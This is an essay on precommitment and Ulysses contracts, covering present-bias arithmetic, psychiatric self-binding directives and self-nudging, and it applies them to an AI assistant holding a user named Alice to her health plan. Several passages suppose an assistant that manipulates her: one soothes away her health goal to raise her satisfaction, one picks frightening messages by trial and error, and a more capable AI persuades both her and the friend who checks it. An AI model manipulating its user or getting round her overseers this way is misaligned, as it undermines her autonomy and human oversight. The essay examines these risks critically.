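# Authorizing a more capable AI to steer you: self-chosen nudging and Ulysses contracts

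## Why people bind themselves, and what a more capable helper changes

Precommitment means acting now to restrict or influence one's own later choices. People do it when they put the alarm clock across the bedroom or ask a friend to keep them from smoking. The standard example is Ulysses (the Latin name of Homer's Odysseus) and the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and live. In the *Odyssey* translation hosted by the Perseus Digital Library, he tells his men to tie him upright to the mast and, if he begs for release, to "bind me more tightly still". He then plugs their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he longs for more and signals with a frown for the men to free him, but they row harder and two of them add rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, they remove the wax and untie him.

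Before reaching the Sirens' island, Ulysses is the planning self, who knows what their song will do to him. At the mast he is the acting self, who wants to go to them and would change his orders, but the crew obey the planning self. An advance instruction to others to hold a person to her plan even if she later objects is now called a Ulysses contract. In psychiatry's version, a patient consents in advance to treatment she may refuse when ill. The sorceress Circe, rather than Ulysses, thought of the wax and the ropes. In the Perseids online edition, she gives him the whole plan, including the extra bonds if he pleads.

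### Preferences that change when the moment comes

Most changes of preference give a person no reason to bind himself. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes a traveller who knows he will want to watch a film tonight and so makes sure his hotel room has a television. He has no wish to watch anything in the morning, but he plans around what he will want in the evening. Another traveller also knows he will want to watch the film, so he asks for a room without a television, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. He now prefers to frustrate a preference he will have later. Schelling's condition for this second kind of case is that the person's preferences at the time of action differ from his earlier ones, and that if he could decide beforehand and rule out a change of mind, he would choose differently from the way he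 knows he will choose.

Such a conflict can arise even when nothing surprising happens. R. H. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, a paper with Ulysses' order to the crew as its epigraph, imagined a person who plans her spending over some period with perfect foresight about her means and her wants. She weights each future date by how far off it is. The weights shift as the dates get closer, so the plan that was best yesterday is generally no longer best today. The one exception Strotz found is when she discounts at a constant rate, giving a date *t* days away the weight *k*ᵗ for some fixed *k*. The relative importance of any two dates then stays the same as time passes, so she would divide her money between 1957 and 1958 the same way whether she decided in 1956 or in 1957. He called this the harmony case. He supposed that most people start out giving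 too much weight to whatever is near, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently.

The simplest way to write down an excess of weight on the present is to count today's payoff in full and multiply every later payoff by one fraction, β, somewhere between 0 and 1:

*U* = *u*₀ + β(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is today's payoff, *u*₁ is tomorrow's, and so on. Economists call the extra weight on today's payoff present bias. Viewed from today, the payoffs for tomorrow and the day after both have weight β. When tomorrow arrives, its payoff gets full weight, while the following day's stays at β.

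A woman with β = 0.5 is deciding on Monday whether to go for a run on Tuesday. The run will take 6 units of effort on Tuesday and bring 10 units of benefit on Wednesday. On Monday both are in the future, so she halves both. The run is worth 0.5(−6 + 10) = +2, and she plans it. On Tuesday the effort is in the present and counts in full, while the benefit is still halved. The run is now worth −6 + 0.5(10) = −1, and she stays at home. She has learned nothing new since Monday, and the following Monday she can sincerely make the same plan again.

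Impatience alone would not produce this. Suppose she discounted at a constant rate, halving the value of everything for each day of delay. The run would be worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 on Monday and −1 on Tuesday, so she would never have planned it. She would be less willing to run than the first woman, but she would not change her mind from one day to the next.

Her options depend on whether she foresees the conflict. If she does not, she is what Strotz called a spendthrift, someone who keeps making plans and abandoning them. If she does, he gave two strategies. She can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for her future self, or she can plan consistently by choosing the best plan she will actually carry out. If a walk takes effort worth 2 and brings a benefit worth 5, its value to her on Tuesday is −2 + 2.5 = +0.5, so she will take it. On Monday, though, she values the walk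 at +1.5 and the run at +2, so binding herself to the run would be worth 0.5 to her then.

Schelling claimed only that people act *as if* two selves took turns in command. In experiments, people tend to take a smaller reward when it is immediate and a larger, later one when both involve a wait. But the economists Gul and Pesendorfer set out to explain the same choices with preferences that stay consistent over time, building on an analysis of self-control. A reversal in someone's choices is therefore weak evidence that she has two selves with rival aims.

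The arithmetic also doesn't show that Monday's preference is the right one. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, Schelling (1980) recalls resolving as a boy to toughen himself for the Antarctic by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made the decision each evening while he was warm, then woke up cold in the night and cursed the boy who had made it. Someone who resolves in December to run before breakfast all January may have foresight, or may just have forgotten how unpleasant it is to spend half an hour gasping for breath. Schelling adds in the 1982 lectures that he writes about getting out of bed only when he is awake, so his account leaves out the self who would rather stay there.

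Strotz raised much the same difficulty by asking at which date a man is sovereign over his own affairs if he sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it. He thought the idea of consumer sovereignty had no meaning here, because the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". His one practical suggestion was to trust a person's judgment about future dates so long as none of them is close. That gives a modest reason for siding with the planning self, since the runner weighs 6 and 10 equally on Monday but gives one of them half weight on Tuesday. But this reason concerns only how she weighs the numbers, so it doesn't help if she had the 6 wrong.

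### Three ways to get the same run

Suppose she, or somebody helping her, wants the run to happen. The two selves disagree by one unit on Tuesday, and there are several ways to make up that difference.

| Means | Running, valued on Tuesday | Skipping, valued on Tuesday | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty of 3, due on Wednesday, for skipping | −6 + 5 = −1 | −1.5 | The price of skipping |
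| Effort down from 6 to 4.5 | −4.5 + 5 = +0.5 | 0 | How hard it is to run |
| Benefit valued at 13 instead of 10 | −6 + 6.5 = +0.5 | 0 | What she wants |

The penalty is a commitment device, an arrangement a person chooses that makes departing from her plan costly or impossible. She might leave money with a friend on Monday and ask him to give it away on Wednesday if she has not run. A payment due on Wednesday counts half as much to her on Tuesday, so any sum above 2 outweighs her reluctance, and if the device works she keeps the money.

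Cutting the effort by more than 1 also works. She lays out her shoes and picks a route that begins at her own door. Calling this a nudge is a simplification. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters behaviour, without removing options or making them much more or less burdensome, and a cut of 1.5 out of 6 looks like a change in burden. The label fits better if the 6 is read as felt effort, part of which is the bother of getting started and depends on what she happens to see when she comes home. A pure nudge, such as a well-timed reminder, works through attention, which the formula leaves out. A nudge she designs or chooses for herself is a self-nudge.

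Raising the value she puts on the benefit from 10 to 13 is goal shaping, which is influence that changes what a person wants rather than helping her do what she already wants. The penalty changes the consequences she faces, and putting the shoes by the door makes it easier to start, but neither changes how much she values the benefit. Someone who observes only that she went running cannot tell which of the three influences led her to do it.

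With the effort still at 6 and β at 0.5, on Monday she wants to run if she values the benefit at more than 6, but on Tuesday she runs only if she values it at more than 12. Her preferences on the two days conflict only when the value is between 6 and 12, so a helper that shapes her goals can end the conflict by raising the value to 13 or, just as well, by lowering it to 3. At 3, the run is worth −1.5 to her on Monday and −4.5 on Tuesday, so she neither plans to run nor runs, and she has nothing to reproach herself with. Anyone who judged the helper by how seldom she breaks her resolutions, or by how content she is, would rate both results as complete successes.

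None of this makes goal shaping sinister in itself. Raising β above 0.6 would also get her out of the door, and Strotz thought a good upbringing sometimes does roughly that. He wrote that training changes some people's tastes, while others learn to behave consistently even though their tastes stay the same. Schelling treated self-management as a matter of tactics and excluded changes in values such as those that come with religious conversion. Yet in the same essay he wondered what smokers would pay for a painless and reliable way "to quit even wanting" cigarettes. Assuming 30 million customers and counting only the money they would save on tobacco, he arrived at a minimum of around $100 billion. People can strongly want their wants changed, but it is hard to say when a change is the one they asked for.

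Commitment devices have their own weakness, which is that they cannot adjust to unexpected events. Suppose a storm on Tuesday raises the effort to 11. Had she known, the run would have been worth −0.5 to her on Monday, and she would not have planned it. Both selves now agree that she should stay in, but she still incurs the penalty of 3 if she does. An irrevocable device would be worse, because it would force her to run in the storm. Strotz thought that this kind of uncertainty, about future tastes as well as opportunities, was the reason people do not precommit far more often. An obvious remedy is a helper that can judge whether she has a good reason to skip the run or is just making an excuse.

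### Alice and her assistant

Human helpers already hold people to their earlier plans. Strotz saw the firms that manage the money of highly paid actors as the logical conclusion of the wish to precommit. Unlike a rope, a helper with judgment has to decide what to do when the person changes her instructions. Schelling asked whether, if we promise a man that we will frustrate him later and he then releases us from that promise, we must still keep it against his express wishes, and whether we may.

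For Schelling, the plainest case was Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three seamen hold Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg. He knows what is about to happen and why, and he pleads clearly not to be burnt, but they disregard him. Afterwards he shows no sign of a grievance. Schelling expected his audience to agree that anyone who loved Ahab should have helped to hold him. But in this telling Ahab had not asked for it beforehand, as Ulysses had. The wound seems to justify what the seamen do, even without advance permission. It is therefore unclear how much permission adds when someone has given it, and whether permission alone would be enough if the benefit were less obvious. Schelling's list of troubling cases includes a daughter starving herself to be thin, and few people would want to help her keep that resolve.

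*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the helper is an AI system. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. She gave the earlier instruction clearly and calmly, and it covered exactly this situation. But the later request is what she is asking for now, and it is her dinner. If the assistant refuses, it is disobeying her. It is also engaged in authorized steering, which is influence on a person's choices by another mind, permitted by that person in advance for stated goals.

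So far, a waiter with a good memory could do the assistant's job. Carroll and colleagues then change the story. Alice's assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she settles into eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might have found the outcome horrifying. Her case is like that of the runner whose 10 became a 3. The paper then formally models situations like this, in which an AI's actions can change the preferences people use to judge it.

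An assistant can do this without being especially clever. The arrangement is harder to assess when the helper is a superior digital mind, meaning an AI system, existing or hypothetical, that is much better than the person at predicting and persuading her. The assumption is that on Monday it can forecast what Alice will do on Tuesday more accurately than she can, that it can find the considerations and wording that would move her, and that she has no practical way of retracing how it found them. It need not be conscious, hostile, or able to use force. Almost everything people know about binding themselves comes from helpers of roughly their own ability, or from ropes and bank accounts, so applying any of those lessons to such a mind is a conjecture that needs its own argument.

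Relying on a more capable AI is a large step beyond relying on a crew like Ulysses's. His crew had no part in making the plan, since he had barely finished explaining it when the island came into view. Their task was easy to specify and check: tie him up, row, and untie him when the singing stopped. The wax in their ears protected them from the song and also kept them from arguing with him, since they could not have heard his replies. They shared his risk too, because they would have died with him if they had steered for the beach. Circe had the knowledge and supplied the plan, but she was not on the ship to enforce it. Only the Sirens had the power to change what a man wants. A superior digital mind could fill all of these roles. It could suggest to Alice which goals to adopt, hold her to them when she objects, and afterwards lead her to be glad that it did. Ahab's lack of grievance is some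 evidence in the seamen's favor, because they restrained his body without trying to change his opinions. Alice's gratitude would be harder to interpret, because the AI could have produced it.

Does Alice's authorization make the steering legitimate if the AI may have helped form the goals she authorizes it to serve? And what would ensure that the AI keeps doing what she asked, when it can judge that better than she can? Ulysses's crew needed almost no supervision, because everyone could tell when the song had ended and they could let him go.

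## Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

A manic episode usually comes on and fades gradually, so there may be no moment when everyone can agree that it has begun or ended. Whoever has promised to hold a patient to his plan must judge both, while the patient insists, sometimes fluently, that he is well. Patients, psychiatrists and lawyers have argued over such promises since the 1970s, and have worked out this kind of Ulysses contract in more detail than any other. It is usually called a self-binding directive, and it can cover admission to hospital as well as treatment.

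Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells a case from 1982. A man known as J.S. agreed to take an experimental medication in a research unit and later refused it. The unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override the refusal, so the unit dropped him from the programme. When J.S. was back on his usual antipsychotic and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

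### P's directive

Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, designed a directive around a patient they call P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. When he is well, he keeps in close touch with his two grown-up children and pursues an interest in music. His manic episodes last a few months each, and in one he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. His family recognize the early symptoms and report them, but at that stage P still looks in control and refuses treatment, and doctors usually find him below the threshold for compulsory care. By the time he reaches it, he has already done himself great harm. For three years he has asked doctors to detain and treat him as soon as an episode begins, though he hates compulsory treatment and expects it to be harrowing.

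The proposal depends on P's decision-making capacity, meaning his ability to make a particular treatment decision when it arises. Capacity requires more than intelligence. In mania, its loss is mainly associated with the patient's failure to recognize that he is ill and to apply to himself information he understands in the abstract. He might explain accurately what mania does to people and see no reason to think it is happening to him.

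P writes his directive while he is well. A clinician first confirms that he has capacity, that nobody is pressuring him, and that experience of his earlier episodes supports the treatment he requests. J.S. would have failed the last check, because his drug was experimental and he had no past experience of it.

Next, P lists the signs that an episode is starting: fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Many people do several of these things when they are well, so the list is useful only as a description of P. He can also specify how many of the signs must appear before anyone invokes the directive.

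When the signs appear, the team offers P the treatment he chose, but nobody may force him to do anything yet. If he refuses it, they must assess his capacity immediately, and the assessors must take his list and his history into account. If they find he has capacity, his refusal stands. If they find he has lost it, they detain and treat him as the directive recommends, unless new clinical information counts against doing so. A tribunal or court supervises in the usual way. P can also say how long he thinks treatment should last, what to try if it fails and what would show that he has recovered. These wishes guide the clinicians but don't bind them. Once his capacity returns, he can review what happened and keep, rewrite or cancel the directive.

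The list prompts the assessment and also informs it. Somebody in early mania can be coherent from one minute to the next, and the illness shows in the contrast with the rest of his life. A doctor who has never met P may see a cheerful, talkative man with views on scripture, but reading the directive would let the doctor recognize how the episode that left his flat empty began. Gergel and Owen acknowledge that this lowers the threshold at which doctors would consider coercion.

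Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of patients admitted with mania had impaired capacity, and another in which assessors using a structured method agreed well with one another. But the patients in the first study were already ill enough to be in hospital, so it doesn't show how early a loss of capacity can be detected. P wants help before he gets that far. In his own statement he asks for admission "even if I seem to still have some control". He may not get that under the model, because if he has started bible-bashing but the assessors find that he still has capacity, he stays at home, just as he does now.

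### Refusing while still competent

Gergel and Owen say a directive should not be able to bind P at that stage, because anyone with capacity must be free to revoke it. They justify overriding P afterwards by appeal to precedent autonomy, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that the decisions a person made while autonomous keep their authority after he has lost his autonomy. Dworkin's view does not support binding a competent person, since, as the philosopher Zak Kopeikin notes, he held that present autonomy overrides precedent autonomy while the person remains competent.

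Dworkin's condition is stricter than theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* reports that he gave the earlier self control only if the person had lost the general ability to act from genuine preference, character or conviction, and not just the capacity for one complex decision. It is doubtful whether mania does that to P, who still knows who he is and remembers his earlier episodes. A rival view in the same entry gives authority to the present self as long as she can still value things, even if she needs help to act on her values. A manic man with religious convictions arguably meets that condition.

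The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser raised a more basic objection in the 1980s. As Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth report in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020), she objected to treating a patient's initial consent as absolutely binding once the patient resists, since in many areas of law it is dubious to rank a person's past wishes above her present ones. A related philosophical argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it is unclear why past interests should count. This is a serious problem for directives about dementia, because the person who wrote the directive will not recover. It has less force for P, who will recover within months and live with the results.

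In *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract When Ulysses is Competent to Refuse*, John Davis (2008) argues that carers who enforce the contract are respecting the patient's autonomy over time, not deferring to a past wish. Enforcement lets her shape her circumstances as she wishes, and she is the one who will experience the consequences. Giving her whatever she wants now serves her autonomy only now, so her present competence does not settle whether to enforce the contract. Gergel and Owen read Davis as relying on the fact that the patient's wishes when well predominate over her life as a whole. If so, the argument would weaken for somebody who was manic for most of each year, though she might need a directive even more.

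Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, also defend binding a competent patient. They focus on the stage between remission and relapse, which they call spiralling, when warning signs have appeared but the patient still passes the usual test of competence. One of their examples is Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. After a long time without symptoms, she decides she no longer needs her medication. She becomes distrustful, hears voices, disappears, and lives on the streets until the police bring her to an emergency room. Treatment works and she goes back to her job, but then the cycle starts again.

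Standing and Lawlor argue that competence comes in degrees. Lucy may meet the usual standard when she refuses treatment and still be less competent than she was when she signed the contract. Doctors could compare the two levels, or they could set a higher standard for someone who has a contract. Standing and Lawlor point out that Ulysses might pass a competence test at the mast. He could say that every sailor who tried to reach the Sirens has died, that this proves only that the attempt is very risky, and that he can't think of a better death. That answer would show that he can understand, remember, reason and communicate, which are the abilities the test measures.

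The example is persuasive partly because readers already know that Ulysses is under a spell, whereas a doctor must judge a patient's condition from signs. Standing and Lawlor answer that the interference is temporary. Someone who sees a man about to step onto a damaged bridge may hold him back until it is clear that he knows about the damage. Similarly, doctors may treat Lucy until she is stable and then let her cancel the contract. But stabilizing a patient takes much longer than asking a man about a bridge, and by the time Lucy is free to cancel, the treatment she objected to is over.

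Standing and Lawlor also need to distinguish spiralling from a real change of mind, and they use a patient called Jack to show the difference. In one version, he makes an appointment with his psychiatrist and explains that he wants to cancel the contract. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped taking his medication, and he announces that he no longer needs it. In the first case, Jack has reconsidered his plan, and his doctors should respect that. In the second, they should look for evidence that he reconsidered and enforce the contract if they find none. Standing and Lawlor admit that this will sometimes mean treating a person who had truly changed her mind.

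They would limit the damage with a long list of safeguards. Only the patient may start the process, and only after some number of relapses, which they don't specify. She may commit herself only to treatment that she has already tried and found effective. They borrow one safeguard from Dresser, a clause in which the patient states when her directive should no longer apply. For example, she might say how much physical restraint she is willing to undergo, and the contract would lapse if enforcing it required more.

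In practice the two positions may be closer than they sound. Gergel and Owen let what P wrote influence whether assessors find that he has capacity, while Standing and Lawlor let it raise the standard he has to meet. Either rule could lead doctors to treat him at the same point. The rules can lead to different decisions when the assessors have read everything and still conclude that P has capacity, because Gergel and Owen would then have them leave him alone.

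*Binding the Self* (*Ethics*, 2023) proposes that a person can bind herself only insofar as her earlier will expresses, better than her later will, the values that are still hers. This condition does not depend on capacity. It fits Lucy, who presumably still cares about her work while she is living on the streets. P's case is less clear, because Gergel and Owen defend overriding him on the ground that mania changes his values, including his sense of responsibility towards his family. He fails the condition if those values have gone, but meets it if they are still his and he has only lost sight of them, as a sleeping man still loves his children. The second description seems better for an illness that passes, but assessors could not easily check whether it is true of P.

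### When the patient asks to be locked up

Lundahl and colleagues describe a different kind of request. People with borderline personality disorder, which involves rapid changes of emotion and recurrent suicidal or self-harming impulses, sometimes come to Swedish emergency units and say they will accept admission only if it is compulsory. They fear that as voluntary patients they would give in to an impulse and leave. The request and the impulse may be only hours apart, and in most cases the person is competent at both times.

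Lundahl and colleagues conclude that doctors should refuse. They accept compulsory care only when there is good reason to believe that the patient lacks capacity and that the care will help her, whatever she has agreed to. They argue that both are in doubt for this group. Clinical guidelines advise against hospital stays of more than a few days, and there is no evidence that admission protects these patients from suicide. A clinician who takes over may also stop the patient from learning to get through a crisis herself, which leaves her more dependent the next time. Some clinicians answer that it is better to be safe than sorry. Lundahl and colleagues reply that this assumes detention is the safe choice, though they concede that nobody knows whether a single night of it does any of this harm.

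They also dispute the claim that a contract expresses what the patient *really* wants, because people change their minds and a destructive wish can be as much a person's own as a prudent one. They suspect that many who appeal to the authentic self first decide which wish has better consequences and then call it authentic. They take no position on other diagnoses, and they allow that such contracts may be suitable where an illness such as mania takes away competence. Their argument shows that a sincere and competent request for restraint is not evidence that the restraint will help.

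### What patients say

The largest study of patients' opinions used an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the written reasons of the 565 who gave clear ones, of whom 82% were in favour. This share is probably higher because only 31% of neutral respondents gave usable reasons, compared with 64% of supporters and 72% of opponents.

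| Reason | In favour (463) | Neutral (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking can be valid when I am ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Harm to rights, respect or autonomy | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Practical harm, such as unsuitable treatment | 2% | 22% | 9% |

Supporters described a definite shift in their thinking, and many wrote about their ill self as if it were another person. One supporter already gives staff permission for detention and wrote that "it gives back the power to me". Some supporters also had first-hand experience of coercion, since 36% had been detained, compared with 25% of opponents.

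The opponents gave different reasons. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and did far more damage when depressed. This person expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment of both and doubted that any argument would help. A third had a controlling family and feared a commitment that might last forever. But others wanted doctors to have more freedom, and one preferred doctors' judgment on the day to "some guess made the previous year". The US President's Council on Bioethics similarly held that, in advance care planning generally, no legal document can replace wise choices made on the spot.

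One opponent approved of making a plan while well, but added, "I may have changed my mind about things and not updated the original plan". This is a problem for Standing and Lawlor, because Jack's case assumes that people who change their minds will make an appointment to say so. Some will not get round to it, so a contract that nobody has cancelled is only weak evidence that its author still agrees with it.

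There are reasons to be cautious about the 77%. The mailing list had 20,134 addresses, and the number of completed questionnaires, from patients and carers together, was only 5.6% of that. People interested in advance planning were probably more likely to answer. Those who gave reasons were mostly white British, female and well educated, and nobody checked their diagnoses. The question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. It asked about respecting a care plan that the person no longer agrees with "during an episode of illness", without mentioning force or saying whether the person still has capacity. Gergel and colleagues infer from the written answers that most people assumed capacity would be lost, and only twelve respondents worried about doctors acting before then. That fits Gergel and Owen's model, but the question never raised this problem, so the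 answers are poor evidence of how many people it troubles. Most respondents presumably also answered while they were well, in which case the survey mainly reflects what people want when planning ahead rather than when ill.

Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, interviewed six people with bipolar disorder, six relatives and five professionals in Germany, and held a focus group with five researchers. The discussions were hypothetical because German law has no such directives. Most participants saw more benefit than risk in them. One patient thought that people who had asked for forced medication in advance would feel differently about it afterwards. A professional worried that a relative might produce the directive during a family quarrel and declare that it was time to use it. Patients wanted a say in which professionals took part,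 and interviewees suggested that an independent psychiatrist should assess capacity alongside the treating one.

Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared research from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They found that people in all three countries tended to approve of the directives and to worry about practical matters, such as whether anyone could find the document in a crisis, but had few or no worries about increased coercion. This is hard to reconcile with Potthoff and colleagues, who write that all their stakeholder groups raised that concern. The two papers share several authors, and the comparison draws on work by the same research teams, so it should not count as independent confirmation of the British and German results.

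### The law and how little people use it

Of the three countries, only the Netherlands had a statute for self-binding directives when Scholten and colleagues described the law in 2023. Article 4 of the Dutch law on compulsory mental health care lets anyone aged 16 or over who has capacity write a directive with the professional who treats them. An independent physician must assess the person's capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment, its maximum duration and the conditions for ending it. Scholten and colleagues mention no date on which the directive itself expires or needs renewal, though they list outdated content as a problem.

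An earlier Dutch law had allowed such directives since 2008. Gergel and Owen describe one under which a woman with bipolar disorder would face six weeks of compulsory admission and treatment if she showed two of eight signs, which included unusual spending, buying presents and inviting people to dinner. They object that this version apparently went straight from the signs to treatment, without any check on whether she had lost capacity, so a generous mood before a holiday might have been enough. The newer procedure can be too slow, because legal authorization can take more than four weeks. People with mania often regain capacity in about a month, so help that P wanted early could arrive when he no longer needed it.

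England and Wales had no specific provision for Ulysses contracts in 2023, but a patient could partly achieve the same effect by combining two existing laws. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, she could write an advance request to be assessed and admitted under the Mental Health Act 1983 if she later showed certain symptoms and had probably lost capacity. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that admission was necessary. They could take her request into account but would not have to follow it.

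Few people have used the Dutch provision. Gergel and Owen reported in 2015 that take-up was extremely small and possibly falling, and they blamed the complexity of the safeguards. They also found no major empirical research on how the directives worked. The evidence is much better on whether patients like such contracts than on whether the contracts work. Standing and Lawlor cite interviews in which people gained confidence and insight from writing them, but this doesn't show that the contracts prevented any harm. Scholten and colleagues say that psychiatric advance directives as a whole significantly reduce involuntary admissions. Most of those directives only state preferences, however, so the result can't be assumed to apply to a document meant to make an involuntary admission happen sooner.

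### Alice by the same standards

Alice told her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food and later told it to disregard that. On Gergel and Owen's model, the assistant must follow the later instruction, because she understands what fast food is and what it does to her, and so has the capacity to revoke the earlier one. Gergel and Owen would also object to comparing her case to mania, which they think is misrepresented by examples of weak will, such as savings accounts with a penalty for early withdrawal. Making the assistant hold firm would require an argument for binding competent people. Davis's argument would work, since Alice will live with the consequences of what she eats, but it isn't specific to illness and would apply to almost anyone with a plan. Four features of P's situation make the psychiatric case defensible, and Alice shares them only in part.

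P's mania recurs, and people who know him can recognize it. Alice's appetite recurs too, and an assistant that predicts her well might see it coming sooner than P's family sees his mania. But predicting a request does not show that anything is wrong with the judgment behind it. Alice's warning signs, such as a long day at work, would be even more ordinary than buying presents.

P also knows what he is asking for, because he has been through both the illness and the treatment. People can disagree about how much experience is enough. IJFAB's *Involuntary Treatment of the Mentally Ill*, on a bioethics journal's website, describes a proposal by Elyn Saks, a law professor who has schizophrenia and has undergone involuntary treatment. She would have patients sign a contract after recovering from their first psychotic episode. Alice has years of experience of her own dinners but none of a more capable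 AI holding her to a plan, so in that respect she is closer to J.S. and his experimental drug. No such AI exists yet for her to learn from, and if one did, she would judge it by her memories of evenings when it had chosen the words that persuaded her.

In P's case, the family who notice the signs, the doctors who assess him and the tribunal that reviews his detention all help decide whether his refusal counts, and they can disagree with one another. Alice's assistant does all of these jobs itself. She could ask a friend to judge whether her refusal counts, which might work reasonably well with present systems but probably not with a superior digital mind. One psychiatrist can check another because they have similar training and see the same patient, but a friend who predicts Alice less well than the assistant does would have little basis for checking its judgment. The assistant might also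 be able to persuade the friend.

Finally, P's goals of keeping his possessions and protecting his family are his own. He is not fully independent, since his clinicians must approve the treatment he chooses and can sometimes detain him whatever he writes. Treatment also changes what he wants, but it returns him to wishes he has expressed through years of remission and that his children could describe. Alice's wish to be healthier began as her own too. In the version where her assistant soothes that wish away, she ends up content, and nobody can compare her with the earlier Alice unless someone other than the assistant remembers what she wanted.

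## Self-nudging, and AI systems that steer on request

P needs other people to enforce his plan, because when the time comes he no longer agrees with it. Most people who want to eat better or exercise more need far less help. They can stop buying biscuits or leave their running shoes by the door. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, call this self-nudging and argue that governments could teach people to do it well by sharing what researchers have learned from nudging others. A self-nudger has to know that something in her surroundings affects what she does, and how to change it. Their model for this kind of teacher is Circe, whose advice Odysseus carried out himself.

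### Nudges of one's own

Reijula and Hertwig describe four kinds of self-nudge. The simplest is a reminder, such as a note on the car door to open it with the hand farther from the door, so that the driver has to turn and will see any cyclist coming. Another kind changes how easy something is to reach. Somebody who eats too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, which gives her time to reconsider while it softens.

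People can also put social pressure on themselves. A man who worries about his drinking might find out how much other people drink and write himself a note about where he ranks. A woman who wants to exercise might appoint a colleague as "commitment referee", who can make her wear a rival football team's shirt for a day if she lapses. The shirt is a penalty, so strictly speaking this is a commitment device, not a nudge. Reijula and Hertwig allow even harsher measures, because someone who restricts her own options doesn't limit anyone else's freedom.

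The fourth kind is framing, or describing the same choice to oneself differently. A person wondering whether to jog in miserable weather can think of it as a choice about the next hour, or about whether she is someone who keeps fit rain or shine. The runner with β = 0.5 shows why the wider view can help. On Tuesday, the run is worth −1 to her, so she stays in. But if she believes that whatever she does today, she will do again next Tuesday, she is deciding about two runs. Next week's run is still wholly in the future, so it adds +2, which is what this week's run was worth to her on Monday. Together the runs are worth +1, so she goes. Only her belief that today's choice predicts next week's makes the difference, since the run is as hard as before and she wants the benefit no more than before.

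Reijula and Hertwig offer their examples as illustrations and did not test them. Their main argument is that self-nudging escapes the usual objections to nudges by governments and employers, which are that such nudges often work without the person's knowledge. They checked all 14 food-placement studies in one meta-analysis and found that the experimenters never told participants what they had moved or why it might affect them. Someone who has put the chocolate spread in the fridge knows both. She also decides how hard the arrangement will be to undo, and she isn't dealing with an official who knows more than she does. So nobody has manipulated her or substituted their judgment for hers.

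Reijula and Hertwig are less confident that self-nudging helps people find out what they really want. A policymaker might mistake a man who thinks sweets are worth the extra weight for one who lacks self-control, and the man himself is less likely to make that mistake. But every self-nudge favours one side in a conflict between impulse and plan, and they admit that keen self-nudgers could become rigid and lose their spontaneity. They reply that too little self-control causes more suffering than too much, and quote Schelling, who took a similar view in 1985. Both judgments are about people with ordinary tools, whereas a tireless AI assistant could carry out every resolution its user made, including unwise ones such as a boy's resolution to sleep with too few blankets.

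### Handing the job to an assistant

One of Reijula and Hertwig's examples shows that someone else can carry out a self-nudge. They describe a study of shoppers who signed up for deliveries of organic food boxes. Many had been unhappy with their impulse buying in supermarkets, and most thought the scheme brought their shopping closer to their intentions. Customers don't design the scheme, but they understand how it works when they sign up, and they can see what is in the box. If that is enough for a self-nudge, an assistant that orders from a shopping list Alice has approved would also qualify.

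Now suppose the assistant tries different messages and repeats whichever ones lead to a healthy dinner. After a month, it has settled on a message at about six o'clock that mentions Alice's father's heart attack. Neither Alice nor anyone else decided to frighten her, because the assistant found the message by trial and error. She chose the goal but doesn't know the method, so Reijula and Hertwig's defence of her autonomy no longer covers her case.

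She could ask to see a log of the messages. With a current system and a few dozen messages, she might well spot the pattern and forbid it. A log would help less with a superior digital mind, because she could read every message and still not see why it had chosen that wording for that evening. In the example of the runner's two Tuesdays, the assistant tells her that if she stays in today, she will probably stay in next week as well. Believing this is enough to turn −1 into +1. If the assistant is the better forecaster, she has good reason to believe the forecast but no easy way to check it. Even an honest forecast can steer her, because the assistant chose it from many true things it could have told her, knowing how each would affect her.

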